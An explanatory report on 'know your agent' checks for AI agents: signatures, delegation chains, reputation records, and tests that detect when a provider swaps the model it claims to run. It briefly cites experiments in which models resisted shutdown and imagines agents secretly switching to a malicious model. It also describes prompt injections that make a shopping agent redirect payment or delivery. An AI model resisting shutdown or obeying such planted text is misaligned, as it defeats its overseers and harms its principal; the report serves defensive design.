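# Identity and reputation records for AI agents that deal with strangers

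## The problem of dealing with an unknown AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for someone with little step-by-step supervision. Agents shop, book travel, fill in official forms and negotiate prices, so they often deal with firms, public offices and people who have never encountered them before. "Know your agent", or KYA, is the usual name for checks on who an agent is, who sent it, what it may do and how it has behaved. Some of these checks are already in use, some are only proposals, and nobody yet knows how to build a few of them.

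### One order

Suppose a two-person workshop sells restored coffee grinders online. A customer tells an AI shopping agent to buy a restored grinder for under $250. The agent orders one for $220 from the workshop's website, enters a delivery address and pays by card. The workshop has never dealt with the customer, the agent or the company that runs the agent, and it may not even know that software placed the order.

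A seller learns little about an AI agent from a payment that clears. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. At shops that do not accept Link, the wallet issues Muse a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. A workshop that receives an order paid with such a card learns that there is money behind it, but not who sent the agent or what the customer allowed. The name on the order could belong to the customer, or to someone whose account a thief has taken over. Perhaps the customer asked for an electric grinder and the agent bought one with a hand crank. The customer may then dispute the charge, the bank may take the money back weeks later, and the workshop may not get the grinder back. If the same agent orders forty grinders overnight for forty addresses, the workshop does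 not know whom to contact.

The agent knows little more about the workshop. It has a web page, but cannot tell from it whether the workshop exists, whether the grinder in the photograph is the one that will ship, or whether anyone honours the refund policy. The page may also contain a prompt injection, which is text planted for the agent to read as an instruction ("send the payment here instead"). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that changes too slight for a person to notice could hide one in a page.

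Shops have sold to strangers by mail for well over a century, and card companies already have rules for disputes. Those rules may well be enough for buying a coffee grinder. But *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for the heads of public services and established businesses, points out that they assume the person using the account is also the person making the request. An agent separates these roles, so that one party chooses, another pays, and a third wrote or runs the software that did the choosing. Many dealings also involve no card company. Loosemore's examples include challenging a parking fine, pursuing a housing repair and applying for special educational support for a child. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes suggest how a signed instruction, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record could fit together, but he says he does not know whether the approach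 will carry over to benefits, health and housing.

### The parties

The **developer** trains the AI model. The **operator** is the person or firm that runs the agent, and the **principal** is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the customer who wanted a grinder. The **counterparty** is whoever must decide whether to deal with the agent. Here it is the workshop, but it could also be a tax office or another agent. A **record keeper** is a bureau, registry, platform or protocol that stores the history of agents' dealings and answers queries about them. The workshop's order had no record keeper, and most such orders today have none that a small seller could consult.

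One party can fill several of these roles. A start-up that rents a model from OpenAI and sells a shopping assistant is an operator but not a developer. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a laptop to buy concert tickets is both operator and principal. The operator matters a lot to the workshop because it is often the only party besides the customer with day-to-day control over what the agent does. There are also many operators. Link alone serves about 200 different agents, from Muse to niche apps (Konrad, *How AI Assistants Are Spending Real Money*, 2026).

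"Principal" and "agent" are legal terms, but calling the customer a principal and the software an agent does not bring in the law that usually comes with them. Loosemore warns that the words do not make the software a legal person or settle who pays when something goes wrong. The workshop cannot sue a piece of software, so it needs a person or company to hold responsible, and nothing in the order form obliges anyone to accept that responsibility.

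### What a digital signature proves

Most schemes for identifying agents rely on digital signatures. A computer generates a matching pair of very large numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the signer's computer combines the message with the private key to produce a short string, the signature, which is sent with the message. Anyone who has the public key can run a check on the message and signature. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced that signature for exactly that message, so it fails if somebody changes $220 to $2,200 along the way. The signer can safely publish the public key because working out the private key from it would take more computation than anyone can manage in practice.

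If the operator signed the grinder order, the workshop could be sure that the order came from a holder of the operator's private key and that nobody had altered it after it was signed. But a thief who had stolen the key could also produce valid signatures. The workshop also needs some reason to think that the public key belongs to the company it takes the operator to be. For that, it must rely on someone it already trusts to vouch for the key, much as a web browser relies on outside authorities to vouch for the keys of websites. A signature also can't show that the order was sensible or that the customer wanted it.

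An identifier is a string that refers to only one agent, such as a serial number. Anyone can copy an identifier, so presenting one doesn't prove an agent's identity. A credential is a signed statement about an agent that a counterparty can check. Delegation is the grant of limited authority from a principal to an agent, or from one agent to another. A credential can record this grant. For example, it might state that "this agent may spend up to $250 on a coffee grinder before Friday" and include a signature that traces back to the customer.

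Loosemore recommends that a service receiving such a request first check the operator's signature, then check that the permission covers this exact action, that it hasn't expired and that the customer hasn't cancelled it. In the final step, the service applies its own limits, such as capping the amount or asking the person to confirm again before anything irreversible. These limits protect against an agent that an attacker has taken over, since a well-behaved agent would stay within its permission anyway.

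### Four separate questions

The workshop's worries fall under four questions: which agent is this, on whose authority does it act, how has it behaved before, and who is accountable if it does harm? People often combine these questions under the word "trust" or "identity", but a good answer to one does not answer the others.

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, which relayed a story by Axios, reported that large American banks were finding agents they had never vetted operating inside customers' accounts. In many cases the customer had given the agent a username and password. The account holder has then authorized the agent, though the bank's terms of service may forbid this, but the bank doesn't know which agent it is dealing with. Loosemore points out that a login is evidence that somebody controls the account, but doesn't prove that a human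 performed the action.

An agent with a verified identity can still be risky to deal with. A prompt injection can make a well-known operator's agent do something its principal never asked for, even though every signature is valid and the counterparty knows exactly which agent it faces. An agent that went on sale this morning can have a verified identity and a valid permission but no past conduct. An agent that has satisfied a thousand sellers may still have nobody behind it who will compensate the next one if the deal goes wrong.

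Banks have started to say who is responsible when an agent causes harm. According to the headline of *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026), they are telling customers that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked. This makes the party least able to inspect the software responsible for its failures, and a court or regulator may not accept that.

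Chan and colleagues propose separate tools for some of these jobs. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent, as a tail number identifies an aircraft. *Identity binding* ties the agent, or its actions, to a legally recognised person or company. The researchers compare this to a licence plate, which can be traced through a registry to someone responsible for the car but doesn't show that person's name. Identity binding could help a court determine on whose behalf an agent made a contract, and it can matter even when the identified party is only partly to blame. *Certification* covers checkable claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without human review, or how it handles sensitive information.

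Past conduct is the hardest thing to fit into this scheme. The paper treats incident reporting as a separate mechanism, and it leaves open whether agent IDs would need a registry or a reviewing system to be useful. People usually look to the credit bureau as a model for such a system. It collects reports from lenders about how borrowers have repaid, keeps a file on each borrower, and sells the file, or a score computed from it, to other lenders who have never met the person. A lender that sends in reports is called a *furnisher*. The workshop has no history with this agent, but a few hundred other shops may have one, and a bureau for agents would let the workshop draw on their experience before it posts the grinder.

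The other common model is the identity document. A passport is a state's statement that a certain face goes with a certain name and date of birth, and a border guard who trusts the state can rely on it without knowing the traveller. People turn to this model because agents lack an issuer that strangers will trust. A passport does not show whether its holder pays debts, so the two models serve different purposes. Both are weaker when applied to software because they depend on the holder staying the same from year to year, whereas an operator can run a thousand copies of an agent or replace the AI model inside it overnight.

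### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "know your agent" (KYA) copies "know your customer", the rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities and monitor their transactions. Ayers (2026), in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, traces those rules to the 1970s and 1980s, when money had begun to cross borders faster than trust and accountability could keep up, and argues that agents have created the same problem again. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* describes KYA as applying to software the logic of both "know your customer" and "know your business", the equivalent term for checks on companies. Biometric Update's *KYA emerges as essential tool to ensure agentic AI is trustworthy* (2026) notes that knowing your agent used to mean knowing a human one, such as a realtor. An identity specification that the company Vouched donated to an industry body in March 2026 is now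 called "Know Your Agent Operating System", according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*.

Definitions of KYA vary in scope. Experian's *What is Know Your Agent (KYA)?* covers who the agent is, whom it acts for and whether it is authorised to act. PYMNTS has much the same list. Ayers adds accountability for every action and continuous monitoring to check that the agent stays within approved limits. None of these definitions mentions a history that one seller could pass on to the next. This omission is odd for Experian, a large credit bureau whose business is sharing such histories. Many firms that use the term therefore define KYA more narrowly than its full sense, which includes past conduct.

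The workshop also has less time and money for checks than a bank does. A bank checks a client when they open an account, has staff to do it, and can spread the cost over years of business. The workshop has one order for $220, two people and perhaps a few seconds before the checkout page times out. Its checks must be nearly free, so most of the work has to happen before the agent arrives. Ayers, who runs the identity-verification company Socure, insists that agent checks are worthless without thorough checks on the humans behind them. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point holds wherever a person must ultimately pay.

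### How much agents buy, and how they arrive

AI agents still place a very small share of orders. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, according to a New York Times figure cited in Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). That is 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier.

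Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by a company that screens online orders for fraud, put agent orders on Forter's network at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. A multiple that large mostly reflects a starting point close to zero. The report also put the average agent order at $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. More than half of the agent orders in the last week of November came from Muse, which was about two months old.

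Traffic from AI services to American retail sites rose 91% on Cyber Monday compared with a year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe counts consumers who click a link, so the figure may include people who then make the purchase themselves. Far fewer adults trust AI to handle transactions for them (23%) than have used it for some shopping task (54%), according to figures that accompany *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026).

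The route these orders take may matter more for keeping records on agents than their number. Some agents buy through a commerce protocol, an interface through which the shop knowingly gives the agent access to its checkout. Others use the shop's ordinary pages, as a human shopper would. Of the agent orders that Forter detected, 15% came through ordinary pages in the week of 7 September 2026 and 80% in the week of 23 November. These orders are not always anonymous, since Forter recognised the agents and some agents sign their web requests. But Forter can count only the orders it detects, and a workshop with two staff detects far fewer.

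Loosemore advises organisations to plan for two futures at once. In one, agents declare themselves and the checks apply to them. In the other, many agents can hardly be told apart from their users, and KYA covers only those that volunteer or have no choice. For undeclared agents, he relies on safeguards on the action itself: a spending cap, fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. The workshop could adopt all of these without knowing anything about the agent, but they would not help the workshop recognise the same agent on its next call.

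## What counts as one and the same agent

A credit file covers one borrower, but it is much less clear what an AI agent's record should cover. If a workshop complains about forty grinders ordered overnight, a record keeper could file the complaint against the AI model, the shopping assistant that uses it, the copy that placed the orders, or the company that runs the assistant. That choice determines which future orders the complaint will be linked to.

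### The candidates

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four levels of identity for AI agents, including the *model*, *agent* and *workload* levels. At the model level, the subject is the trained AI model, above all its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. It stays the same until somebody retrains it, and every company that runs the same weights runs the same model. At the agent level, the subject is one configured deployment, which consists of a model, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), its tools and usually some memory. An operator can change any of these in a minute. At the workload level, the subject is one running process, which may last only seconds. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once.

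The *delegated* level concerns authority that a person or organisation has granted, and it lasts as long as the grant. Otsuka and colleagues don't give it the same status as the other levels, because a model, a configured agent or a process can each hold one. It works more like a job title, in that "the software now shopping for this customer" refers to whatever has that job, just as "the executor of the will" refers to whoever has that role.

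*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fifth candidate, the *instance*, defined as one user plus one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session. Two customers of the same assistant have two instances. In the paper's version of the tail-number comparison, people can use the number to look up one aircraft's own incidents and repairs as well as what is known about its type. The proposed identifier therefore has two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to the instance. If the underlying model changes, the shared part should change too.

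Unlike an aeroplane, which flies for decades, a session that buys a grinder may close after ten minutes and never place another order. Chan and colleagues expect an instance's own incidents to matter more once agents persist for long periods. An assistant that kept one memory of its user for years would be more like the aeroplane.

### Prediction and sanction

A record may help a seller predict how the next order will go, and it may deter misconduct because somebody stands to lose business if the record turns bad. Each candidate for what counts as the same agent therefore faces two tests: whether its past conduct still predicts its future conduct, and whether anyone is left to sanction if it misbehaves. With human borrowers, the same person meets both tests, so credit bureaus rarely need to separate them.

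Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, draw a related distinction for the law. *Thin* identification ties an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick* identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty can fall on the system that did the wrong. They use twins, Anna and Betty, to show how penalizing the wrong unit can fail. Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does, so if Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If each is content as long as one of them succeeds, the law has to treat the pair as one. Thin identification is enough for penalizing a person or company, but thick identification suits prediction, because the past behavior of a unit with stable goals should be the best guide to its future behavior.

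### The model changes overnight

The operator might move its shopping agent to a cheaper model but keep the name, prompt and memory. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested such a swap in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026). They gave three models the same persona, rules and memories of having resisted pressure. They then ran the agents through scenarios from 12 regulated fields, and some scenarios pressed the agent to break a rule. Across 5,760 runs, including control conditions, they compared each agent's words with its actions.

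With identical files, Gemma followed the rules 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%, so GLM broke them about twice as often as Gemma. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely statistically significant, and swapping GLM for DeepSeek made no detectable difference. Every model professed strong commitment to the rules in every run, so an interview would not have revealed a change of model. The scenarios were multiple-choice and came from one benchmark, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in shopping.

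The model behind an agent can change without any decision by the operator. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose among eight products on a mock retail page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products, and its preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top.

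After a swap, the old record is a weaker guide to what the agent will do, but the operator remains and still has customers to lose. The record should therefore be tied to the model and its configuration under the prediction test, and to the operator under the sanction test. The same model can also have many operators. If many strangers download a model that often misreads delivery addresses, its record predicts errors for all of them, but penalising one user for an error in another's order would deter nobody.

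Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, take the opposite view of the swap. They define the agent as its identity, its memory and its "body" of code, prompts and tools, and treat the model as a replaceable part. They moved one agent between servers, chat services and models, and it kept its memory and its list of past tasks. This definition makes sense for a customer who wants the assistant to remember an unfinished errand. It doesn't help the workshop much, because Zhao and Zhao say their results do not establish that the agent behaves the same way after being moved.

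### One model, two prompts

Two operators can rent the same model and give it different instructions, and how much those instructions change its behavior can depend on the model. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had almost no effect on the other two models. The surrounding software can also affect performance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 retail tasks under four scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15.

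The model matters more in larger comparisons of coding agents. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 81% of the variance in ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the particular pairing, using only the runs that allow a proper comparison. Over all 166 runs the shares are 53%, 38% and 9%, but most of those runs use a model and a scaffold that appear in no other run, so their effects can't be separated. A model's record is therefore a good guide to the skill of an agent with a new prompt, but it is unknown whether it is as good a guide to honesty towards sellers. The two operators are still separate businesses, and penalising one does not affect the other.

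### A thousand copies under one key

Many operators give all their agents a single API key, a password-like string that software sends to an online service. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

If a thousand copies of an agent have the same model and prompt, pooling their history helps predict how each will behave. One busy night of orders across all the copies shows more about the configuration than one copy would show in months. But the orders are not independent trials. A misleading product page that fools one copy will probably fool many, so forty bad orders may reflect a single fault.

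Sanctions work poorly when copies of an agent share a key. A shop that blocks the key also blocks every copy serving a customer the shop has no complaint against. Blocking a single copy does the operator no harm, because the operator can start another at once.

It is also unclear whether a penalty on one copy would matter to the others, as with the twins. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. They take this as a sign that some models care about their copies as well as themselves. This is weak evidence on which to base a penalty, and it is much easier to establish that the operator wants to keep its customers.

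### An agent that creates another agent

Chan and colleagues describe a user whose agent creates several subagents, perhaps running on different companies' models, and has each one make scam calls. The telephone company might have recognized the risk from the history of the parent agent, the user and the models, but every subagent starts with an empty record.

The proposed remedy is for each subagent's ID to include a link to the agent that created it. Investigators could then trace a call back through these links to the original agent, and from there to the user. This works only while the links survive, and a user can break them by manually copying the instructions into a new session. The subagent may also no longer exist by the time the victim complains, leaving only the people and firms further up the chain to sanction.

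### An honest agent under attack

Suppose a prompt injection on a web page makes the customer's agent send the grinder to a different address. The agent's model, prompt, operator and key have not changed, so years of good conduct would not have predicted the incident. The incident does help predict how other agents with the same model and configuration will behave, because a similar page will probably work on them too. It suggests that they are easy to trick, which is a different fault from dishonesty.

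The immediate response is most useful when aimed at the instance, because the hostile text sits in one session's history and closing that session removes it without interrupting anyone else's shopping. The attacker is the proper target for sanctions but is often out of reach, while the operator can at least improve its defences. An entry that said only "wrong address" would look like evidence of fraud, so the record needs a way to mark a suspected attack. Operators would then have an incentive to blame ordinary mistakes on attacks, so somebody would have to check their claims.

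### The case for a layered record

These cases suggest that each entry should name several subjects at once. The argument runs as follows:

1. A record is worth keeping only if it helps to predict conduct or gives someone a reason to behave well.
2. An agent's conduct depends on its model and its configuration, and either can change while the other stays the same.
3. A penalty works only on a party that lasts and has something to lose, which usually means the operator.
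4. No single identifier follows the model, the configuration and the operator through all their changes.
5. An entry should therefore give the model version, the configuration and the operator, and a counterparty should be able to search by any of them.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need to penalise AI agents directly, since their human principals often cannot foresee or monitor what the agents do. For today's small purchases, the operator looks like the better target, if only because it has a bank account and a reputation to protect.

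Someone might reject the fourth premise and set a rule for what the identifier follows, but the two simplest rules both have flaws. If every change of model or prompt created a new agent, an operator could clear its record by editing one sentence of the prompt. If no change ever did, the record would go on describing software that had been replaced. *Governable Individuals* (2026), on robots that keep learning, describes this fault in registered identifiers: "the name outlives the substrate it named". Selling the identity to another operator would create a similar gap, because the record would describe an operator that no longer ran the agent.

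Three fields may not be enough either. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models under three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. These shares don't contradict the 81% above, which covers only differences in ability between agents. An entry should also record what the agent was attempting, because an agent that only does easy tasks, such as buying socks, will have a better record than an equally good one that files insurance claims.

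The main objection to layers is that they add paperwork and divide the evidence. Suppose an operator uses four model versions in a year, tries 25 prompts with each, and handles 3,000 orders. Each of the 100 combinations then gets an average of 30 orders. If the true failure rate is 2%, a combination with 30 orders has about a 55% chance of showing no failures (0.98^30). Even with 480 runs per model in their main comparison, Kang and colleagues could only place the 3.3-point gap between 0.7 and 6.2 points. A record keeper would have to combine layers to say anything useful about a new configuration, for example by starting from the operator's overall failure rate.

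Layers also give each party someone else to blame. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, a household asks its AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection, and three months later the FBI arrives because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network. The main systems insist that they followed the household's instructions, a mapping service says it only relays data, and the subagents no longer exist. A layered record could make this worse if it lets the operator blame the model's developer and the developer blame the operator's prompt. The obvious fix is to hold the operator answerable for every entry by default and let it pursue its suppliers afterwards. The other layers would then help explain a failure without excusing anyone from dealing with it. The case for layers is strong on that condition, though small sellers would need a summary rather than the full file.

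### Can outsiders tell which model is running?

The model version in an entry would normally be whatever the operator reported. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an agent could earn a good reputation and then secretly switch to a malicious model. Most research on detecting swaps concerns a more ordinary case, in which a company sells access to one model but runs another to save money.

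*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial services with answers from the official weights. If a service's answers resemble one another more than they resemble the official model's, the service is running something different. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an alteration. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than $1. Compressing a model to save memory also changes its answers, so a flag does not prove fraud.

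Later work tested harder, more realistic cases. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods against services that swap models at random or evade benchmarks. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) tries to detect services that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each answer would be from the advertised model. It then corrects for any shift across the whole batch, which honest differences in settings can cause, and counts the answers that still stand out.

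The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a substitute gave one answer in ten, the test caught the swap with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it caught nothing, even with 400 requests. The test by Gao and colleagues also caught nothing when TokenRhythm adapted it to this task and allowed for the same honest variation. That test was designed for changes that affect every answer, so this failure doesn't contradict its earlier success.

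Both API-TAIL and the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) need a copy of the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT. For closed models, an auditor can compare a service with the developer's own service. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for unofficial resellers using fingerprints, which are patterns in a model's answers to chosen questions. Of the 24 endpoints they tested, some of which were for open models, 11 failed and another three deviated substantially. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a model's identity without proving it, and that a single pass is weak evidence of which model the endpoint will use a week later.

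These tests are of little use at the workshop's checkout, because they need many answers to chosen prompts and the workshop sees only one order. A record keeper could run them on an operator's model supplier, but a supplier that recognised the test prompts could send only those to the genuine model.

An alternative is to recognise a model from its ordinary behaviour. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 50 scaffolds. After controlling for the task and the scaffold, it found stable patterns that belonged to the underlying model. Ramil and colleagues propose making such a behavioural fingerprint one layer of an agent's identity. It might expose a crude model swap, but finding the small differences that Kang and colleagues measured would take hundreds of observed decisions.

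Hardware offers firmer evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can measure the software it loads and sign the result with a key held in the chip. A counterparty could then check the signed measurement against the weights the operator claims to use. Cai and colleagues see this as a way to prove model integrity, but with trade-offs among security, speed and providers' willingness to adopt it. Weaker forms of attestation are already common. SPIFFE, a standard for giving running processes their own credentials, confirms which process or machine is running, but Ramil and colleagues note that it does not confirm which weights are in use. Even a perfect measurement of the weights would not show what the agent has just read, such as a hostile web page.

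## Proving which agent is acting and what it may do

A record helps the workshop only if the workshop can tell that an order comes from the operator and agent the record describes. Computer security distinguishes three steps. **Identification** is claiming to be a particular party, usually by presenting an identifier. **Authentication** is testing that claim against evidence an impostor would struggle to produce. **Authorization** is deciding that the party may do a particular thing.

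Suppose an order arrives labelled "agent 4471". The label identifies the agent, but anyone could have typed it. A valid signature from the operator's key authenticates the order. Even with that signature, an order for a $400 grinder is unauthorized if the customer had set a $250 limit. Permission can also be given without naming anyone, as with a gift card that lets its holder spend $50.

### When to believe an ID

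In the scheme proposed by Chan and colleagues, an ID is an identifier together with information about the agent, such as its operator or past incidents. A counterparty can rely on that information only if four conditions hold:

1. The ID arrives exactly as its author wrote it.
2. The apparent author really did write it.
3. The ID belongs to the agent that presents it.
4. The counterparty trusts the author.

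*Tampering* means changing an ID on its way to the counterparty, for example by deleting a recorded incident. In *ID spoofing*, an attacker writes a false ID under a respectable operator's name. In *instance spoofing*, the ID is real but the wrong agent presents it, like a driver using somebody else's licence.

Encrypting the connection guards against tampering, and a signature exposes a forged ID. It is harder to stop one agent from using another's genuine ID. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID cryptographically to each of the agent's outputs, so that a copied ID would not match another agent's messages. But an operator that does the binding itself could still attach its best agent's ID to a worse agent's orders.

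Cryptography cannot show that an ID's author is trustworthy, and even a trustworthy author makes mistakes. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its risks. An ID that linked to the card could have passed every technical check and still described the model incorrectly.

### One signed order

Web Bot Auth is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It lets automated software sign its requests to websites, using the general method in *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024; RFC 9421). The encryption websites already use protects only one connection at a time, and a request to a shop often goes first to a security company such as Cloudflare, which opens a second connection to the shop. A signature inside the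 request stays with it across both connections.

The grinder order might go through these steps:

1. The agent's software chooses which parts of the order to sign. These could include the shop's domain name, the page address and a digest, a short string computed from the order's contents that changes if the contents change.
2. It adds the current time, an expiry time, a label for the key and a nonce, which is a random string for use only once.
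3. It writes all of this out in a fixed format, called the *signature base*, and signs it with the operator's private key.
4. It sends the order with three extra headers, the lines of information that accompany a web request. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, Signature holds the signature itself, and Signature-Agent gives the web address where the operator publishes its public keys.
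5. The shop's server fetches the public key from that address or uses a stored copy. It checks that the signature hasn't expired and that the nonce is new.
6. The server rebuilds the signature base from the order it received and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.

The workshop would probably leave the checking to a company like Cloudflare. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Cloudflare checks agents for two card-network schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay. Agents register with the card network, which hosts their public keys. Every signature must include a nonce, and a tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, so a shop can welcome agents that browse and be stricter with those that pay.

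A signature protects only the parts it covers. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, requires a signature to cover only the shop's domain name and the address of the keys, and it doesn't require a nonce. Somebody who got hold of such a signature could attach it to an order for forty grinders from the same shop at any time until it expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. It leaves the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a shop that takes orders should require one.

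Meunier and Major warn that even a signature over the whole order does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. Visa's guide for merchants, *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, goes further and presents the signature check as ensuring that the request comes from a trustworthy source. Any such assurance must come from Visa's decision to approve the agent, because the cryptography cannot provide it.

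The address in the Signature-Agent header is the most useful part for a record keeper. An operator can replace its keys without changing the address, so a shop can recognise an operator it dealt with last year. But an operator can also abandon the address and start again with a new one, and the draft gives shops no way to share their opinions of an agent.

### Website certificates and public logs

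The workshop still needs to know whose address it is. Websites have had a similar problem since the 1990s, and they use certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and every web browser comes with a list of authorities to trust. For many years, any authority on the list could vouch for almost any domain without the domain's owner knowing.

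In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates. One covered Google's domains, and somebody used it to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not warn the browser makers or the public. The Google certificate came to light in late August, when a user in Iran saw a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google used. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. The Dutch government, which had bought DigiNotar certificates in good faith for its websites, had to replace them quickly.

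Google had no easy way to discover a certificate issued in its name. Its engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Anyone can read the logs, and their mathematical structure exposes attempts to delete or alter old entries. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to be in such logs. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the domain's owner can now find it soon afterwards.

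The Agent Name Service (ANS), an open specification under the Linux Foundation, applies the same arrangement to agents. An operator registers each agent under a domain name it controls, and a public log records the registration. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* explains that another agent can then check that the name is bound to the domain, that the registration is current and that the agent holds the right key. In the site's example, the agent's name also includes a version number. Registering with ANS would give the workshop a readable name and a dated registration history. The published specifications are still drafts.

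In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) imagines a company that uses a procurement agent to compare suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it towards recommending the supplier's products. Sine argues that ANS would let the company check whether the agent's owner or software had changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS.

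The log might not reveal the change in this example. If the supplier bought the whole firm that ran the agent, it would also acquire the domain and the keys, and the log would show nothing new unless the rules required the buyer to report the sale. The nudge could also come from a new prompt or a model on another company's servers, and a check of the registered software might not cover either.

### Passing authority down a chain

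The customer's permission may pass through several agents before it reaches the workshop. The customer's assistant might hand the purchase to another company's buying agent, which hands the payment to a third agent. Each handover is a signed grant that names the receiving agent's key. A grant may narrow the permission it passes on but never widen it, a rule Otsuka and colleagues call *scope attenuation*.

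| Grant | Spending limit | Permitted purchase | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to assistant | $250 | One restored grinder from any shop | Friday |
| Assistant to buying agent | $230 | One restored grinder from the workshop | Tonight |
| Buying agent to payment agent | $220 | This order only | In ten minutes |

The workshop starts by checking the customer's signature on the top grant, which contains the assistant's key. It uses that key to check the assistant's grant to the buying agent, and continues down to the payment agent, which must sign the order. It also compares the limits at every step. If the buying agent had granted $300 and the payment agent had placed an order for $280, every signature would be valid, but the workshop should still refuse because the last agent may do only what all the grants above it allow.

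Current practice is often much cruder. An agent may reuse the customer's login token, the string that a website accepts as proof of an earlier login, so the shop sees only the customer. Otsuka and colleagues describe a better method from the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that writes login standards. This method uses "on-behalf-of" tokens, which put the customer and the agent in separate fields so the shop can see that an agent is acting and for whom.

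KYA-OS, the specification that Vouched donated to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, goes further by covering the agent, the person and the permission in one set of proofs. Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, compare it to a power of attorney. A title company handling a house sale may never have met the seller's attorney, but it can learn from a notarized document whom the attorney represents and what the attorney may do. Under KYA-OS, an agent presents its identifier, a credential that links the request to its user, and a credential in which the user states what the agent may do. A shop can check all three without having dealt with the agent or its operator before.

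The specification has three levels. Level 1 lets organisations begin with the login systems they already have. Level 2 adds full checking of the delegation and support for cancelling it, and Level 3 adds permanent audit trails. A shop should therefore ask which level an agent's operator has reached.

Keisner and Hobbs also write that KYA-OS addresses a fourth question, whether the agent has a track record of behaving as it claims to. But the three proofs contain no such history, leaving services to apply their own monitoring and reputation signals.

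### Cancelling a permission

A customer who changes their mind needs to cancel the permission before the agent uses it. Withdrawing a key or credential before it expires is called revocation. The simplest substitute is a short lifetime, like the payment agent's ten minutes, which limits the damage even if nobody notices a problem. Otherwise, the shop must ask the issuer whether a permission is still valid, or the issuer must tell the shop when it isn't.

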